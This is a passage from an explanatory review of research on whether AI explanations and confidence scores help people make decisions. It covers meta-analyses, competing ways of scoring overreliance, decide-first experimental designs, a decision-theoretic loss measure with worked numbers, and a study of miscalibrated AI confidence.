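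Studies in clinics have often not tested whether explanations help clinicians. For example, *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* compared an AI with dermatologists at several German centres and found that the AI had higher balanced accuracy. It did not examine explanations, or whether the AI changed how dermatologists treated their patients. To learn whether explanations help in practice, a hospital could give two groups of clinicians the same predictions and show explanations to only one group. It could then follow up both groups' patients, including those whose predictions the clinicians rejected.

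## What pooled results and studies of measurement show

Many experiments on explanations were too small to detect a modest benefit or harm, and their results often conflict. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to get a more precise average. Some experiments measure accuracy and others use different measures, such as the error in an estimated price, so analysts first convert the results to a common scale. They often use Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary), with a correction for small samples. If people working alone average 70%, people with an AI's help average 75%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, g is about 0.5.

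### Two comparisons with opposite results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07).

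An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, shows how both results can be true. Participants did different tasks with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
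| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI helped people a great deal with the hotel reviews, but it was more accurate alone than people were with its help. With the birds, people and the AI together did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Their pooled results fit this idea. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46, from 0.28 to 0.66). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54, from −0.71 to −0.37).

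The experiments varied far more than chance would explain, so the averages say little about any particular hospital or website.

The same researchers have since automated the work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, describe a meta-analysis in which AI agents find the papers, extract the results and update the averages. It covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, and leaves out simple classifiers. Almost none of its experiments were in the earlier analysis, but it found the same pattern:

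| Meta-analysis | Compared with | Effects | g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | People alone | 370 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| 2024 | The better of the two | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| 2026 | People alone | 1,955 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| 2026 | The better of the two | 171 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The last row has few effects because most of the 420 papers did not test the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes. A second AI system from a different developer checked samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include and found no wrong numbers among the results, but the researchers' own checks were small.

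### What explanations add

Neither of these comparisons isolates the effect of explanations, which requires comparing people who see predictions and explanations with people who see only predictions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compares explanation-supported decisions with unaided ones, using data from 4,589 participants. Any gain in such a comparison includes the benefit of the prediction. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, for example, most of the clinicians' improvement came when they saw the AI's diagnosis, before they saw any explanation.

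*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies that measured how well people performed alone, with an AI's predictions, and with both predictions and explanations. On average, people performed better with predictions and explanations than alone, but no better than with predictions only.

In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in results between experiments with and without explanations, or between those with and without confidence scores. They suggested that researchers give both topics less attention. That suggestion goes further than the evidence, because experiments with explanations may also have had different tasks, participants and AI systems from those without. An average over all explanations would also combine a path through a maze, which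 people can check, with a saliency map, which they often can't. The researchers suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to test this.

The 2026 analysis did find that people gained more from generative AI, compared with working alone, when it gave explanations (p = 0.002). Chatbots' explanations may have helped in the way that ChatGPT's comments seem to have helped students with law-school questions. But this comparison is also between different experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory. They did not correct for the number of factors they tested.

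All these analyses pool performance, which can improve just because people accept more predictions, whether right or wrong. They therefore can't show whether explanations helped people reject the wrong ones.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies of a different outcome, the trust that people report. They found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. People can trust an AI more without making better decisions, so this result doesn't contradict Schemmer and colleagues.

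### The same decisions, scored three ways

Studies that measure behaviour can also disagree because they count it differently. Raees and Papangelis found three scoring systems in the 22 experiments they reviewed. Ten experiments used what they call the traditional view, ten the "appropriateness" view and two the "dominance" view. These are the labels that each view gives to four common patterns:

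| First decision | Prediction | Final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

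The person in the third row takes good advice, but this counts as a form of overreliance under the dominance view, because that view is based on both how strongly the AI influences people and whether the influence is good.

The first row matters more for the results. Suppose a classifier with two classes makes 20 wrong predictions. Before seeing them, a doctor has made the same mistake in 12 of the cases, and she keeps those answers. In the other eight her first answer is right, but she switches to the classifier's answer in two. On the traditional view, she followed 14 of the 20 wrong predictions, so her overreliance is 70%. On the appropriateness view, only the eight disagreements count, and she kept her right answer in six, so her relative self-reliance is 75%. Depending on the measure, a paper could describe the same doctor as gullible or as fairly resistant to bad advice.

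Both views are defensible. The doctor would have made those 12 mistakes without the AI, so it seems wrong to blame them on reliance. But if the AI had not agreed with her, she might have looked again and noticed some of them. A hospital needs the traditional figure if it wants to know how many of the classifier's errors its staff will catch.

Raees and Papangelis list feature-based and example-based explanations among the methods that had no effect on appropriate reliance. Only a few of the 22 experiments tested these explanations, and 20 of the 22 used novices.

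### Asking people to decide first

The appropriateness and dominance views require each participant to decide before seeing the AI's advice, but this step may change how people respond to the advice. Buçinca and colleagues included it among their cognitive forcing designs, which reduced overreliance. Spillner and colleagues tested it separately in their student dropout experiment. They randomly assigned participants either to decide first or to see the advice immediately, and showed explanations to about half of each group.

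People who decided before seeing the advice followed significantly more of the wrong advice than people who saw it at once. Their estimated odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high. Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance.

Differences between the two experiments might explain the conflict. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who stopped to think could sometimes spot a mistake in the explanation. Spillner and colleagues' explanations highlighted the three facts about a student that best supported the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right, so thinking longer about those facts would not expose a mistake. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people were more open to advice when they had already put effort into a case.

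The result is also based on only four wrong predictions, which were the same for every participant. Deciding first might have had a different effect with four other students.

Reported trust followed another pattern. These are the averages on a five-point scale:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown at once | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Own decision first | 3.20 | 3.34 |

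A researcher who used only the first procedure might have concluded that explanations lower trust, while one who used only the second might have concluded that they raise it. The difference between the procedures was statistically significant. Participants who said they knew more about university studies reported more trust in the AI but did not rely on it more.

In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a first decision before seeing the AI's prediction. If deciding first changes how much people rely on an AI, the reliance rates in those experiments may not apply to a workplace where the prediction is on the screen from the start.

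### Wrong rate or wrong cases

A person can use a model badly by accepting too many or too few of its predictions, or by accepting the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues' decision-theoretic measure separates these two problems. It compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best possible use of it. The measure uses three scores:

- R is the ideal decision-maker's score.
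- M is the best score that anyone with this information could get while accepting predictions exactly as often as the person does.
- B is the person's own score.

The difference R − M is the reliance loss, which comes from accepting predictions at the wrong rate. M − B is the discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good predictions from bad ones. They add up to R − B, the total gap between the person's score and the ideal score. Scores can count correct answers, but they can also weight errors by severity. For example, a hospital could penalize a missed cancer ten times as heavily as a false alarm.

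The example of the three people who each saw the same 100 predictions, 80 right and 20 wrong, shows how it works. The example doesn't include first decisions, so the calculation here uses all 100 cases instead of only the disagreements, and gives one point for each correct decision.

Suppose first that the information on the screen is enough to recognise every mistake. The ideal decision-maker accepts the 80 right predictions, rejects the 20 wrong ones and scores 100. Person B accepted 75 predictions. The highest possible score for someone who accepts 75 is 95, because even if all 75 are right, they have rejected five right predictions along with the 20 wrong ones. B's reliance loss is the difference between 100 and 95, which is 5. B scored 85, which is 10 below 95, so the discrimination loss is 10.

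Suppose instead that the screen shows only a warning label on 20 of the predictions, and that 15 of those 20 are wrong. The other 80 include five mistakes that nobody could detect. The ideal decision-maker rejects all 20 labeled predictions and scores 90.

| | Person A | Person B | Person C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions accepted | 100 | 75 | 93 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 85 | 83 |
| **Every mistake recognisable** | | | |
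| Reliance loss | 20 | 5 | 13 |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| **Warning labels only** | | | |
| Reliance loss | 10 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If every mistake was recognisable, B's main problem was rejecting the wrong predictions, while C's was rejecting too few. C might benefit from a reminder that the classifier is often wrong, but B would need help to see which predictions are wrong. If they had only warning labels to go on, both chose which predictions to reject about as well as the labels allowed, so a clearer explanation of the same labels could hardly have helped them choose. Most of what they lost came from B rejecting too many predictions and C rejecting too few.

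Person A has no discrimination loss in either case, but this is not a sign of good judgement. A accepts every prediction, so the measure can't show whether A could tell them apart.

The usual definitions also count unavoidable mistakes as overreliance or underreliance. In the example, the ideal decision-maker with only warning labels accepts five of the 20 wrong predictions and rejects five of the 80 right ones. That is 25% overreliance and about 6% underreliance, although nobody with the same information could expect to do better. An experimenter who sees 25% overreliance may therefore be blaming participants for mistakes they had no way to detect.

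Guo and colleagues' measure is harder to apply than an error count because researchers have to work out the best possible use of the display. This is much more difficult for a heat map than for a warning label. If participants know something that the researchers did not include, the ideal score will be too low.

### When the AI is confident and wrong

Confidence scores are useful only if they match how often the AI is right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when scores don't match accuracy. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. In an earlier pilot, people working without AI were right about 26% of the time.

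The researchers called the AI's confidence calibrated when it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, as it was on eight puzzles. It was miscalibrated on seven, where it was low for a right answer or high for a wrong one. The AI had medium confidence on the other five.

| | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after advice | +20 points (18 to 23) | +2 points (0 to 4) |
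| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Automation bias is how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, divided by how often they kept their right answer. Conservatism bias is how often people with a wrong answer ignored the AI's right one, divided by how often they accepted the AI's answer. A value above 1 means the mistake was more common than the correct response. So on the miscalibrated puzzles, people with a wrong answer usually ignored good advice, apparently because the AI sounded unsure.

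Fregosi and colleagues conclude that well-calibrated confidence improves decisions. They also suggest that participants sensed when confidence was miscalibrated, because participants rated the advice on those puzzles slightly less useful (2.09 against 2.21 on a four-point scale). A simpler explanation of the accuracy results is that people followed confident answers and ignored unconfident ones. This strategy works on every puzzle in the calibrated group and fails on every puzzle in the other, because the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether confidence matched correctness. The usefulness ratings depended much more on the AI's confidence (2.48 for high and 1.87 for low) than on calibration.

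Calibration normally describes a model's record over many predictions. If "high confidence" means 90%, a model that is right on 90% of its high-confidence answers is well calibrated, even though one in ten of those answers is wrong. In this experiment, everyone saw the same mixture of matching and misleading labels from a single AI, so nobody used a system that was well calibrated overall. The calibrated and miscalibrated cases were also different puzzles, shown in a fixed order, and some may have been harder than others.

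The experiment still suggests a reason Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect of confidence scores in 2024. Bansal and colleagues' scores were a good guide to when their model might be wrong, but ChatGPT's scores on the law-school questions were not. If people follow confidence scores whether or not they are reliable, the benefit from reliable scores and the harm from unreliable ones may roughly cancel out in an average.
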